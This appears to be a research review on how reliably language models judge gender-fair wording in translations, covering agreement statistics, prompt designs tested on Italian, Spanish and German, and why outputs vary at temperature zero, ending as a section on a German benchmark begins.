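# Language models as judges of gender-fair language: repeatability at temperature zero and agreement with human raters across languages

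## What does the judge have to decide, and what would make it reliable?

Gender-fair language avoids masculine forms for people of any or unknown gender. For example, a German school might write "Lehrkräfte" (teaching staff) instead of "Lehrer" (teachers, masculine). Public bodies publish guidelines on gender-fair language, and researchers want to know how often chatbots and translation systems use it. To find out, somebody has to read the output and label it.

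Researchers increasingly give that job to a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which can also follow written instructions. A model used this way is called a *judge*, and the model or translation system that wrote the text is the *evaluated model*. Researchers check the judge against *human reference labels*, which human annotators gave to the same text. *Towards Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation* (Piergentili, 2026) notes that human evaluation remains the gold standard but is slow and expensive, and that a purpose-built classifier needs training data for each language, whereas a language model can be adapted to a new language through its prompt alone.

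Errors in a judge's labels directly affect the percentages calculated from them. In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2025) gave six language models general requests in French. About 28% of the answers used masculine forms to refer to people in general, and the figure rose to about 79% when the request itself contained such a form. They detected these forms with word lists and text patterns, and used a language model to check which nouns actually referred to people.

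### Gender in the grammar

In German, Spanish and Italian every noun has a grammatical gender, and the words around it change to match. In Piergentili's Italian example, "The children were considered to be astute" becomes "I bambini sono stati considerati astuti" for boys and "Le bambine sono state considerate astute" for girls. The article, the noun, both participles and the adjective differ. A Spanish writer faces much the same choice between "los alumnos cansados" and "las alumnas cansadas" (the tired pupils). German has a third gender, neuter, but marks gender less in the plural, where the article is "die" for every gender. So "die Studierenden" (those studying) shows no gender, although in the singular "der Studierende" is masculine and "die Studierende" feminine.

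A word's grammatical gender can differ from the gender of the person it refers to. Italian "persona" and German "Person" are both feminine nouns that can refer to anyone. A judge that only looked for masculine and feminine endings would get these wrong.

English speakers mark gender in "he" and "she" and in a few nouns such as "waitress", but not in words like "student" or "tall". They can also use singular "they". Dutch falls between English and more heavily gendered languages. *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun* (Redl, Frank and colleagues, 2021) explains that Dutch masculine and feminine nouns have largely merged into one "common" gender, alongside the neuter, but the pronouns still separate "hij" (he) from "zij" (she). Many Dutch words for people also have an optional feminine form, such as "schrijfster" for a female "schrijver" (writer), though "arts" (doctor)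 does not.

The *generic masculine* is a grammatically masculine form used for people of any gender, as when an Italian greets a mixed room with "tutti" (everyone). It is ambiguous because the same form can also mean men only, while a feminine plural refers only to women. *Data From the NeFeLaE Project* gives the French example "Les médecins sont arrivés" (the doctors have arrived), which fits a group of men and a mixed group equally well.

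Readers tend to take an ambiguous masculine form as referring to men. The best recent evidence is a replication across twelve labs, *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* (Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues, 2024). It asked German speakers to name up to three celebrities in each of six categories, such as politicians and singers, and varied only the grammatical form of the request. In the four categories shared with the original experiment, participants could give up to twelve names. On average, they named 2.47 women after the generic masculine, 3.6 after a request that used both the masculine and the feminine, and 5.52 after a spelling with a capital I inside the word ("PolitikerInnen"). Some participants may have read that last spelling as a request for women, because only the capital I distinguishes it from the feminine plural. *A Language Index of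 Grammatical Gender Dimensions* cites an experiment in Italian and German in which people assumed a higher percentage of men in a profession after masculine-only wording than after wording with both forms.

The Dutch evidence is weaker. Redl and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 120 people reading sentences like "Everyone was tying his shoelaces". They found a male bias from "zijn" (his) only among men, and only where the activity carried no gender stereotype. When 80 people evaluated the same sentences, the bias did not appear. The study tested a pronoun after the word for "everyone", so it provides little evidence about nouns for occupations, where the findings in German and French are much firmer.

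### Three ways out, and no agreement on which is fair

A German writer who wants to avoid the generic masculine "Lehrer" has three main options:

- a *neutral form*, which shows no gender: "Lehrkräfte";
- a *paired form*, which names both the masculine and the feminine: "Lehrerinnen und Lehrer";
- an *inclusive sign*, a character or new ending that signals all genders: "Lehrer*innen".

Italian writers have also tried the asterisk, as in "bambin*" (child), and the schwa (ə). Some Spanish speakers use the ending -e, as in "alumne" for a pupil of any gender.

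Each of these forms has a drawback. Neutral forms are sometimes unavailable. Piergentili finds no neutral Italian synonym for "figlio" or "figlia" (son, daughter), so a careful translator of "child" has to use a phrase describing a person whom someone conceived or adopted. Paired forms leave out non-binary people. When a word contains a sign such as an asterisk, the screen readers that blind people use may read the sign aloud or split the word in two.

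Which drawback people accept depends partly on the language. The review *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns* observes that reformers have mostly added feminine forms in languages where nouns carry gender, and mostly removed gender in languages where only pronouns do. This makes a single rule for several languages awkward. Redl and colleagues mention that the Dutch railway company made its language more inclusive by dropping the feminine forms, but a German office that did the same would be back to using the generic masculine.

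Even within one language, authorities disagree about basic questions. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Geschlechtergerechte Sprache* (2023), which applies to the federal government's German texts, forbids the generic masculine, the asterisk and the colon, and asks for paired or neutral forms depending on context. DeGeDe's *Leitfaden zu gendergerechter und diversitätssensibler Sprache* (2022), from a German association for democracy education, says there is currently no "right" solution but recommends the asterisk. The Rat für deutsche Rechtschreibung (2023), the council that maintains German spelling, wants people to address everyone in gender-fair language but considers this a task for society that spelling rules cannot solve. It keeps signs such as the asterisk and the colon out of the official rules, though it acknowledges that people use them.

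The equal opportunities committee of the governing council of Italy's top appeals court asked the Accademia della Crusca, the country's language academy, how to write court documents. The academy's *Risposta al quesito sulla scrittura rispettosa della parità di genere* (2023) recommends neutral or generic wording where possible, accepts the masculine plural elsewhere, and tells lawyers to keep paired forms to a minimum for brevity. It rules out the asterisk and the schwa because neither corresponds to anything in spoken Italian. The Real Academia Española (2024) defends the masculine more strongly. When the governing bureau of the Spanish parliament recommended "las personas usuarias" (user persons) over "los usuarios" (users, masculine), the Spanish academy called the replacement forced and objected that such substitutions can change the meaning. Both the Spanish academy and the bureau advise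 against the endings -x and -e and the sign @.

This disagreement is partly about facts. The Swiss Federal Chancellery defends its ban by arguing that German masculine forms have lost their generic meaning in many contexts, because people now use paired forms much more than they used to. The Real Academia Española maintains that the Spanish masculine is inclusive in many contexts, and that a few exceptions do not prove otherwise. Since they are describing different languages, both could be right. They also disagree about whom fairness is for, which no experiment will settle. Piergentili compared 30 institutional guidelines, half English and half Italian, and found that most of the English ones include genders other than women and men, while most of the Italian ones do not. Even the European Parliament's guideline differs between its two versions, with the English text aiming at "achieving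 equality" and the Italian text at equality between men and women. Piergentili therefore sets paired forms aside as insufficiently inclusive, although they are the first device on the Swiss list.

"Bürgerinnen und Bürger" (citizens, feminine and masculine) is recommended in Bern but falls short of Piergentili's standard. DeGeDe recommends "Bürger*innen", but Swiss federal officials may not write it. A label of "correct" or "fair" therefore means something only under a stated rule. If the instructions to the judge leave the rule out, the judge will still produce labels, based on whatever mixture of rules it learned in training.

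### From words to a label

Even when the rule is clear, the judge has several decisions to make and can get each one wrong separately. For example, Piergentili uses the Italian "L'insegnante è tenuto a rispondere" (the teacher must answer) to illustrate a sentence only partly revised to be gender-fair.

The judge first has to find the people in the text. This is easy with the Italian "insegnante" (teacher) but harder with the French "distributeur", which can mean a distributor or a dispenser. It then has to decide whether the wording gives these people a gender. "Insegnante" does not, since it fits a man or a woman, but the participle "tenuto" (required) is masculine. The judge also has to work out whether that masculine is generic, because "tenuto" is accurate if the passage is about a particular man.

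Finally, the judge has to combine its word-by-word findings into one label for the sentence. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), a study of translation from English into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek, labels a translation neutral only if every reference to a person in it is neutral, and gendered otherwise. Under that rule, one gendered participle is enough to make the teacher's sentence gendered. If the prompt asked for a score from one to ten instead, the same sentence might still score fairly well.

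A "gendered" label also does not mean that a translation is unfair. If the English source makes clear that the teacher is a woman, a feminine Italian translation is correct and a neutral one loses information. Even the cautious Accademia della Crusca wants writers to use feminine job titles such as "avvocata" for women without hesitation. A judge that sees only the translation cannot tell whether the gendering is warranted, so Piergentili also tested prompts that include the source sentence.

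### Repeatability, agreement and validity

People who call a judge reliable may mean any of three properties, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

*Repeatability* means that a judge gives the same answer when it receives the same text and instructions again. Researchers commonly try to secure it by setting the model's temperature to zero, as Doyen and Todirascu did. At that setting, the model should always pick its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Repeatability is worth having, but it doesn't make a judge accurate, since a judge that answered "neutral" to every text would be perfectly repeatable.

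*Agreement* means that the judge gives the same answer as people. It depends to some extent on repeatability, because if a judge gives one sentence two different labels, at least one of them contradicts the human reference label. It also depends on the people, who may disagree with each other. In *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025) had three annotators label the gender of the people in 630 English sentence endings written by language models. They used the majority label, but in 22 cases there was none because all three annotators chose different labels. A human reference label often comes from a vote like this, and the label alone may not show that the vote was close.

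*Validity* means that the labels measure what the researcher wants to measure. High agreement does not guarantee validity, because the judge and the annotators may follow the same rule, and that rule may measure something else. Suppose a ministry wants readers of its job advertisements to think of women as well as men, and counts neutral forms as successes. Brohmer and colleagues give some reason to doubt that neutral forms have this effect. In their full sample of 2,697 people, they compared three forms that make women visible (the paired form, the capital I and the asterisk) with the generic masculine and a neutral wording combined. The visible forms led participants to give about one and a half times as many women's names. Because the comparison pools the neutral wording with the masculine, it cannot show that the two have the same effect. Even so, a judge could label every advertisement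 exactly as the ministry's own staff would, and the ministry could learn little about whom applicants picture.

### Putting numbers on agreement

Repeatability can be checked from the judge's own answers alone, while showing validity requires an argument about what the labels are for. Most of the statistics measure agreement, and they can give very different impressions of the same judge.

A human annotator and the judge might each label 90 of 100 sentences neutral and 10 gendered, but disagree about some of them.

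| | Judge: neutral | Judge: gendered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: neutral** | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| **Human: gendered** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

*Accuracy*, or raw agreement, is the share of sentences on which the two match. Here it is (84 + 4) / 100, or 0.88, even though the judge found only 4 of the 10 gendered sentences, and finding those is usually the purpose of using a judge.

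*Precision* and *recall* show this because researchers calculate them for one label at a time. Precision for "gendered" is the proportion of the judge's gendered labels that match the human's, here 4 out of 10. Recall is the proportion of the human's gendered labels that the judge found, also 4 out of 10. A judge that flags everything has perfect recall and poor precision, while one that flags very little tends to have the reverse. *F1* combines the two as twice their product divided by their sum, so it is low if either is low. F1 is 0.40 for "gendered" and 0.93 for "neutral".

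*Macro F1* is the plain average of the F1 values for all labels, here 0.67. A rare label counts as much as a common one, so poor performance on the rare label lowers the score even if the judge does well on the common one. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* reports a smaller gap between accuracy and macro F1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.92 on accuracy and 0.87 on macro F1 against 1,000 human-labelled translations.

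*Cohen's kappa* starts from a different worry, namely that two raters will often match by luck. If both hand out "neutral" 90% of the time without reading anything, they will both say "neutral" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the sentences, and both say "gendered" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

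kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. A negative value means the raters agree less often than chance would predict.

A judge that labels all 100 sentences neutral has an accuracy of 0.90, which is higher than that of the judge in the table, but its kappa is 0. Anyone who chose between the two on accuracy would pick the judge that gives every sentence the same label.

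Kappa, however, depends heavily on the mix of labels. If human and judge had each labelled 50 sentences neutral and 50 gendered, and again matched on 88, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.76, even though the number of disagreements is the same. A study that reports kappa should therefore also report how common each label was, because kappa is hard to interpret on its own.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. *Fleiss' kappa* handles three or more by comparing every pair of raters on every item. With three raters, an item on which all agree counts as 1, a two-to-one split counts as 1/3 because only one of the three pairs matches, and a three-way split counts as 0. The average over all items is the observed agreement. To get chance agreement, researchers pool all the labels, square the overall share of each label and add up the squares. The final formula is the same as Cohen's.

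Bartl and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.757 for their three annotators' gender labels, which is "substantial" agreement by a common rule of thumb, on a fairly simple question about English text. Human agreement gives a sense of what to expect from a judge, since a judge cannot match all the annotators when they disagree with one another. Doyen and Todirascu compare people with a language model on one small part of the job, deciding whether a French noun refers to a human being in its context. On 2,013 nouns, their two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.944, and GPT-4o mini reached 0.855 against the resulting reference labels. Most of the differences concerned animals and characters with human traits.

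## How is a language model told to grade gendered wording?

Before researchers used language models to grade gendered wording, they mostly matched words. To test whether a translation system gets gender right, annotators mark the gendered words in a human translation, and a program searches the system's output for those words in either gender. The program can score only the words it finds, so it doesn't count synonyms. In *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) reported that systems produced between 42% and 77% of the marked words on sentences from TED talks. They proposed asking a language model to check the gender inflections instead, and found that its judgments correlated well with human ones.

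Hand-written rules for gender-neutral wording are hard to adapt to other languages. *NeuTral Rewriter* (2021) used such rules to make English text gender-neutral with singular "they". Its conclusion explains that other languages are harder because few have established neutral pronouns and endings that a rule could insert.

Neutral wording is especially hard to match because there are many ways to write it. For "as a teacher", a Spanish translator can write "como docente" or "como persona que enseña" (as a person who teaches). Piergentili measured the problem in Italian, using translations by DeepL and Amazon Translate. All of them were gendered, so Piergentili edited some into neutral versions. Each sentence was then compared with a gendered and a neutral human translation and given the label of the closer one. Using BLEU, a standard score based on shared word sequences, this method correctly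 labelled at least 92% of the gendered sentences but only about 52% of the neutral ones, which is close to chance.

### A classifier for Italian

Piergentili next trained a classifier, a small language model that does a single labelling job. It needed many labelled examples, and hardly any large collections of gender-neutral Italian exist, so Piergentili had GPT-3.5 write the examples. The process began with about 200 sets of three words, such as "il vicinato, i vicini, le vicine" (the neighbourhood, the male neighbours, the female neighbours). GPT-3.5 wrote matching sentences around each set, then rewrote them to vary the structure. The rewriting put wrong gender forms into an estimated 40% of the new sentences, but Piergentili kept them for their variety. The final training set had about 240,000 sentences.

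The classifier labelled 90% of the DeepL sentences and 87% of the Amazon sentences correctly, and did about equally well on gendered and neutral ones. It also ranked nine translation set-ups by neutrality in almost the same order as human annotators did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.91 (1 means an identical order). Its labels for individual sentences were less dependable, with F1 for the neutral label ranging from 8% to 88% across systems. F1 was lowest for Amazon Translate, which hardly ever produced a neutral sentence.

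The classifier also worked only in Italian and, because it never saw the English source, could not tell whether gendered wording was warranted.

### Four prompts

In *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation*, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025) tried to remove both drawbacks by writing instructions instead of training a model. Their four prompts differ in whether the judge receives the English source along with the translation, and whether it lists every phrase that refers to people before giving a label.

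The instructions are in English and share the same basic task. The model must find the phrases about people, including verb and adjective phrases, and decide what "social gender" each conveys, ignoring grammatical gender. Short examples show how the two can differ. "I cittadini" (the citizens) counts as masculine, while "la cittadinanza" (the citizenry) counts as neutral although the noun is grammatically feminine. A sentence counts as gendered if it contains even one masculine or feminine phrase.

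These examples build policy choices into the prompt. By listing "i cittadini" as masculine, Piergentili and colleagues decide in advance that a generic masculine is never neutral, which the Real Academia Española would dispute. The instructions contain no example of a paired form or an inclusive sign. Read literally, they make "cittadine e cittadini" gendered, because it contains a feminine phrase and a masculine one, and they leave the model to decide how to classify "cittadin*". The Swiss Federal Chancellery recommends paired forms, so it would have to rewrite the prompt before using it.

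When the judge also receives the English source, it chooses among three labels: neutral, correctly gendered and wrongly gendered. A masculine phrase is correct only if the English contains a masculine cue such as "he" or "Mr", and personal names do not count as cues. A neutral translation is never wrong, even where the English says "Mrs". Piergentili and colleagues concede that this rule fails for sentences about men or women as a group, such as one on men's higher rate of heart attacks, but they count fewer than 3% of their test items as such cases. The instructions don't specify how to label a sentence that genders one person correctly and another wrongly.

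One Spanish sentence shows all four prompts at work. The English source hopes that "the citizens do not feel that they are being swindled or sacrificed", and gives no hint of anyone's gender. The Spanish translation has "los ciudadanos" (the citizens, masculine), "se sientan estafados" (feel swindled, masculine) and "víctimas sacrificadas" (sacrificed victims). GPT-4o answered as follows:

| Prompt (name in the paper) | Phrases listed | Label |
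|---|---|---|
| Translation only, label only (MONO-L) | none | gendered |
| Translation only, phrases first (MONO-P+L) | los ciudadanos: masculine; se sientan estafados: masculine; víctimas sacrificadas: neutral | gendered |
| With source, label only (CROSS-L) | none | wrongly gendered |
| With source, phrases first (CROSS-P+L) | los ciudadanos: masculine, wrong; se sientan estafados: masculine, wrong; víctimas sacrificadas: neutral, correct | wrongly gendered |

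All four labels are right. The phrase lists also show that GPT-4o correctly marked "víctima" as neutral. Like Italian "persona", it is a feminine noun that can refer to anyone. A judge that marked it as gendered would still have given this sentence the right label, and with a label-only prompt nobody could have noticed the error.

### Worked examples and a fixed output format

Each prompt also includes the same eight worked examples, which give the model a pattern to continue without changing the model itself. Piergentili and colleagues balanced the examples between sources with and without gender cues, gendered and neutral translations, and masculine and feminine, so that no answer would seem more common than another. They left these eight items out of the test.

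The judge has to answer in JSON, a text format with named fields. Before the model picks each token, software blocks those that would break the required format, so the model cannot reply "mostly neutral" or add an explanation that somebody would have to interpret. This guarantees only the form of the answer, and a model that would otherwise have hedged still has to pick a label.

In the phrases-first prompts, the model lists phrases before it writes the label, so the list is part of its input when it produces the label. This resembles chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. The label can still contradict the list, because the model generates both. A user could check for this by deriving a label from the list with a fixed rule and comparing it with the model's label. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* reused these formats to judge its own translations.

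### How well the prompts worked

The main test used mGeNTE, a collection of English sentences with professional translations into Italian, Spanish and German. Each language has 1,500 source sentences, half with a cue to somebody's gender and half without. Every source sentence has both a gendered and a neutral translation, which makes about 3,000 translations per language. For "the European citizens", for example, the German translations use "die europäischen Bürger" (masculine) and "die europäische Bevölkerung" (the European population).

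Piergentili and colleagues tried five models as judges: GPT-4o, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Mistral Small 3, and a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for the best commercial and the best open model. The percentages measure only whether the judge told gendered wording from neutral, so "correctly gendered" and "wrongly gendered" both count as "gendered".

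| Judge and language | Translation only, label only | Translation only, phrases first | With source, label only | With source, phrases first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Italian | 75.2 | 84.3 | 52.6 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o, Spanish | 79.4 | 89.1 | 75.1 | 95.1 |
| GPT-4o, German | 87.8 | 90.7 | 81.0 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, Italian | 50.9 | 75.6 | 50.2 | 80.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, Spanish | 50.9 | 79.4 | 56.5 | 83.0 |
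| Qwen 2.5 72B, German | 50.6 | 82.7 | 60.2 | 87.5 |

The paper's text gives GPT-4o's best figure, 95.08%, as its German result. The detailed results list 95.08% for Spanish and 91.76% for German, and the results by sentence type support these figures.

In Italian, GPT-4o's accuracy was 90.72%, compared with 81.37% for the classifier. Exactly half the translations are neutral, so chance agreement is 0.50 however the judge labels them, and these accuracies equal a Cohen's kappa of about 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for the classifier. But GPT-4o beat the classifier only when it listed phrases before giving a label. It did worse than the classifier with either label-only prompt, and no other model beat the classifier with any prompt.

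Every model was more accurate in every language when it listed phrases before giving a label. Nearly all of the gain came from neutral sentences. Given only the Italian translation and asked only for a label, Qwen 2.5 72B got 98% of the gendered sentences right and 3% of the neutral ones. It labelled almost every sentence as gendered, which gives about 50% accuracy on a balanced test. When it listed phrases first, it got 60% of the neutral sentences right, but its accuracy on gendered ones fell to 91%.

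GPT-4o failed similarly in one setup, where it received the source and gave only a label. It recognised 11% of the neutral Italian sentences, against 80% in German and 79% in Spanish. Piergentili and colleagues attribute such failures to models missing neutral phrases and defaulting to "gendered". That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o did so much worse in Italian under equivalent instructions. Anyone adapting a prompt to a new language should probably test it in that language first, even if it has worked well in two others.

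### Judging whether the gender was warranted

The model is given the source so that it can tell correct gendering from wrong, but the figures above don't measure that distinction. When Piergentili and colleagues scored all three labels, with phrases first, GPT-4o's score fell to 77% in Italian, 81% in Spanish and 84% in German. Its lead over Qwen 2.5 72B in Italian shrank from ten percentage points to two.

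The loss is concentrated in the cases that matter most for studying bias, where the English gives no cue but the translation is gendered anyway. In Italian, GPT-4o labelled 90% of these translations as gendered but only 52% as wrongly gendered, so it treated the gender as correct in the other 38%. That share was 37% in Spanish and only 7% in German. The smaller Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), labelled 90% of the same Italian sentences as wrongly gendered, but it recognised fewer than half of the neutral ones.

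Piergentili and colleagues suggest that three labels are harder to assign than two, and that language models make limited use of the source sentence when they evaluate a translation. Neither explains the gap between German and the other two languages. GPT-4o may sometimes have treated an Italian or Spanish masculine plural as the normal translation of an English plural, and so as correct, although the instructions rule this out. The published figures are not enough to confirm this.

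*FairQE* (2026) uses the source text differently, in the related task of estimating a translation's quality without a human translation for comparison. It has language models reason over versions of a translation with the gender swapped. On sentences whose English states the gender, it averaged about 90% accuracy across Arabic, German and Hindi, compared with about 84% for an ordinary language-model judge. Comparing such versions might also help a judge of gender-fair language, though *FairQE* tested whether systems preferred the right gender, not whether they recognised neutral wording.

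### From clean translations to machine output

Professional translators wrote all of those test sentences to be either fully gendered or fully neutral. Real systems produce messier text, so Piergentili and colleagues added 1,080 Italian translations that GPT-4 had produced from English sentences without gender cues. Human experts had labelled each translation neutral, partially neutral or gendered. The team merged the last two groups, which left 740 neutral and 340 gendered sentences.

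GPT-4o again came first, with a best F1 of 87.0% for the neutral label, against 86.1% for the classifier. Most combinations of model and prompt had a precision between 72% and 81%, but recall ranged from 7% to 96%, so the models differed mainly in how many neutral sentences they recognised. Listing phrases first still helped the stronger models, but it lowered F1 for Mistral Small and the DeepSeek-trained Qwen when the prompt included the source.

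These scores look better than they are. A judge that called all 1,080 sentences neutral would have perfect recall and a precision of 69%, for an F1 of 81%. Precision and recall for the neutral label also say little directly about the gendered sentences, but together with the totals they are enough to work out the counts:

| Judge | Neutral sentences recognised (of 740) | Gendered sentences caught (of 340) |
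|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, translation only, phrases first | 694 | 179 |
| GPT-4o, with source, phrases first | 703 | 165 |
| Italian classifier | 696 | 159 |

GPT-4o caught about half of the gendered sentences. With the same two prompts, also in Italian, it had caught about 90% of the professional gendered translations of sentences without cues. The partially neutral sentences are the most likely reason for the difference. A translator's gendered version usually contains several masculine words, whereas a system's attempt at a neutral translation may contain just one gendered participle. This is a guess, because Piergentili and colleagues do not give separate results for the partially neutral sentences.

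Whatever their cause, these errors would distort a researcher's published result. The experts judged 69% of GPT-4's translations neutral, while GPT-4o's labels under the translation-only prompt would have given 79%. A researcher could not have predicted this overestimate from the main test, where GPT-4o with the same prompt missed more neutral sentences than gendered ones.

### What a sentence label leaves out

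A sentence with one masculine participle gets the same label as a sentence with ten masculine words. Piergentili and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish degrees of success, so a system that cut its gendered words by half could show no improvement. The phrase lists might solve this, since anyone can count the masculine entries. Asking for phrases improves the label, but the team could not check whether the phrases themselves are right, because mGeNTE has no human annotation of phrases about people.

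*GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024) is a set of test tasks for Italian. One task is to find the gendered expressions in a sentence. These include masculine or feminine forms used for people of any gender, and mismatches such as "il professore ordinario Maria Rossi", where a woman has a masculine title. A judge that did this well would give researchers a count of gendered expressions, and its mistakes would be easier to trace.

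Another option is to ask the model for a score. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) had a judge rate English-to-Polish translations on five criteria, including gender inclusivity. Scores can express degrees, but they are harder to define precisely. On the general translation criteria, the judge's scores correlated fairly well with a human evaluator's for completeness (0.77) but hardly at all for linguistic correctness (0.14). Agreement varied this much between criteria even with the same model and translations, which is a reason to check the inclusivity score separately before relying on it.

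A neutral label also doesn't show that a translation is good, because a translation can avoid gender by being clumsy or changing the meaning. In one of Piergentili's examples, a system translated "actors", in the sense of key players, as "persone" (people), which is neutral but far too general. The judge's instructions cover only gender, so the judge would probably label such a translation neutral.

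### Newer models and a third label

In the proceedings of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026)*, the organisers list the growing use of language models to evaluate bias as one of the year's trends. In the same volume, Manna, Rescigno and Vanmassenhove ask whether these models can make gender annotation more reliable.

Piergentili tested newer open models in 2026 because an Italian e-learning company wanted software that would flag gendered sentences for its writers, preferably running on its own computers. The models included Microsoft's Phi 4, Meta's Llama 3.3 and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model received the translation-only, phrases-first prompt once in English and once in Italian. The test set combined 750 gendered and 750 neutral sentences from mGeNTE with 400 sentences that mention no people, since such sentences are common in ordinary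 documents.

The old classifier did best, getting 85.6% of labels right. The best language model, Qwen3 32B, is almost 300 times as large as the classifier but got 80.1% right with English instructions and 81.3% with Italian ones. The weakest models scored about 63%. Piergentili reports that the language models had a lower F1 for gendered sentences than for neutral ones, and concludes that detecting gendered sentences is their main weakness. For Qwen3 32B, at least, much of this difference arises because the test has fewer gendered sentences than neutral ones. With Italian instructions, it labelled 78.9% of both the gendered and the neutral mGeNTE sentences correctly, but its F1 was still lower for the gendered ones.

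The 1,500 sentences from mGeNTE also allow a rough comparison with the 2025 results. On these, Qwen3 32B scored 78.9%, up from 73.9% for Qwen 2.5 32B, which had English instructions. In 2025, GPT-4o scored 88.1% with the same English prompt, and the classifier scored 83.1%. The classifier's win in 2026 was over open models that a company could run itself. Piergentili did not test a commercial model as a judge this time, so the win is little evidence of how the classifier compares with GPT-4o's successors.

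Piergentili also added a third label, for sentences without people, to Qwen3 32B's Italian prompt. The model then correctly labelled 81.5% of the gendered sentences, up from 78.9%, and 77.5% of the neutral ones, down from 78.9%. Its overall accuracy at telling gendered sentences from the rest rose to 83.0%, still below the classifier's. The change took a few lines of text, whereas adding a third label to the classifier would have required new annotated sentences and retraining.

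## Does the judge give the same verdict twice at temperature zero?

When researchers rerun a judge at temperature zero, most of its labels stay the same. A few change, and how many depends on the model, the task and how borderline the case is.

### What the temperature setting does

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The *softmax* formula turns these scores into probabilities:

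p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities.

Suppose a judge is about to write its label, and the only possible tokens are "gendered" and "neutral". If "gendered" scores 3 and "neutral" scores 2, the judge will write "gendered" with a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 99.995% at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 100%, however small its lead. At exactly zero, the formula for these probabilities would divide by zero, so the software skips it and picks the highest-scoring token. This removes the random draw, so identical scores always produce identical text.

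### Why hosted models still vary

The scores can change between runs. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI coding tools, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. Outputs count as different if even one word changes, so a judge's labels should vary much less.

The variation starts with rounding. Each score is a sum of many products, and computers round after each addition because they keep only a limited number of digits. The order of the additions can therefore affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Rounding differences inside a language model are normally far smaller.

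The order of the additions depends on how busy the service is. Providers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size varies with demand. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the software splits a long sum into blocks, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers. As a result, the same sentence can get slightly different scores when demand changes.

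Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which says a model's output can vary at temperature zero mainly because batch size varies. This also affects models on chips other than graphics processors. The company rejects the common view that the main cause is the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish.

At temperature zero, the judge repeats its verdict in clear cases, but a tiny change in the scores can reverse it when two labels are almost tied. Suppose "gendered" scores 14.31 and "neutral" 14.30, so the judge writes "gendered". On the next run, different rounding lowers the first score to 14.29, and the judge writes "neutral". At temperature 1, the same change would only have moved the probability of "gendered" from 50.25% to 49.75%.

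A judge that lists phrases before giving a label has more chances to diverge between runs. If it lists the masculine participle "tenuto" on one run and misses it on another, the final label may change even though the possible labels were never close in probability. The gain in accuracy from listing phrases is probably worth that risk.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists two other likely causes without testing them. Some models send each token through only a few of their specialised parts, and the choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch. Providers also spread requests over different generations of hardware.

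Changing the model version is a bigger problem because it can alter every score. Researchers can reduce the risk by requesting an exact version, but they cannot make a provider keep it available. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro but had to drop the comparison when the provider withdrew the older one during the study.

Engineers can at least fix the rounding problem by writing software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS has built this into SGLang, a program for running language models. A research group that runs an open model on its own computers can use it, but customers of a hosted model depend on what the provider has installed.

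### Reasoning models and the temperature setting

Providers can restrict the temperature setting on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) provide the best available check on recent models in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026, they ran 21 judges at temperature zero, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

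However, they kept reasoning to a minimum so that the judges would be comparable. They switched it off for GPT-5.4, left it off for Claude Opus 4.6, where it is off by default, and limited Gemini 3.1 Pro to 128 reasoning tokens. Their runs don't show whether these models accept temperature zero while reasoning at length, and later models may have different rules. Anyone using a newer reasoning model as a judge should check the provider's current documentation and report both the temperature and the reasoning setting. Setting the temperature to zero should rarely be a problem with an open model, because whoever runs it controls how the software picks tokens.

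### GenScore-DE: a retest on German wording

Direct evidence about gendered wording comes from GenScore-DE, which Schmidt and Hess built in *Tackling the Generic Masculine* (2026) to measure how gender-neutral a chatbot's German is. An organisation might use it to check whether a new system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every conversation) changes the chatbot's wording.

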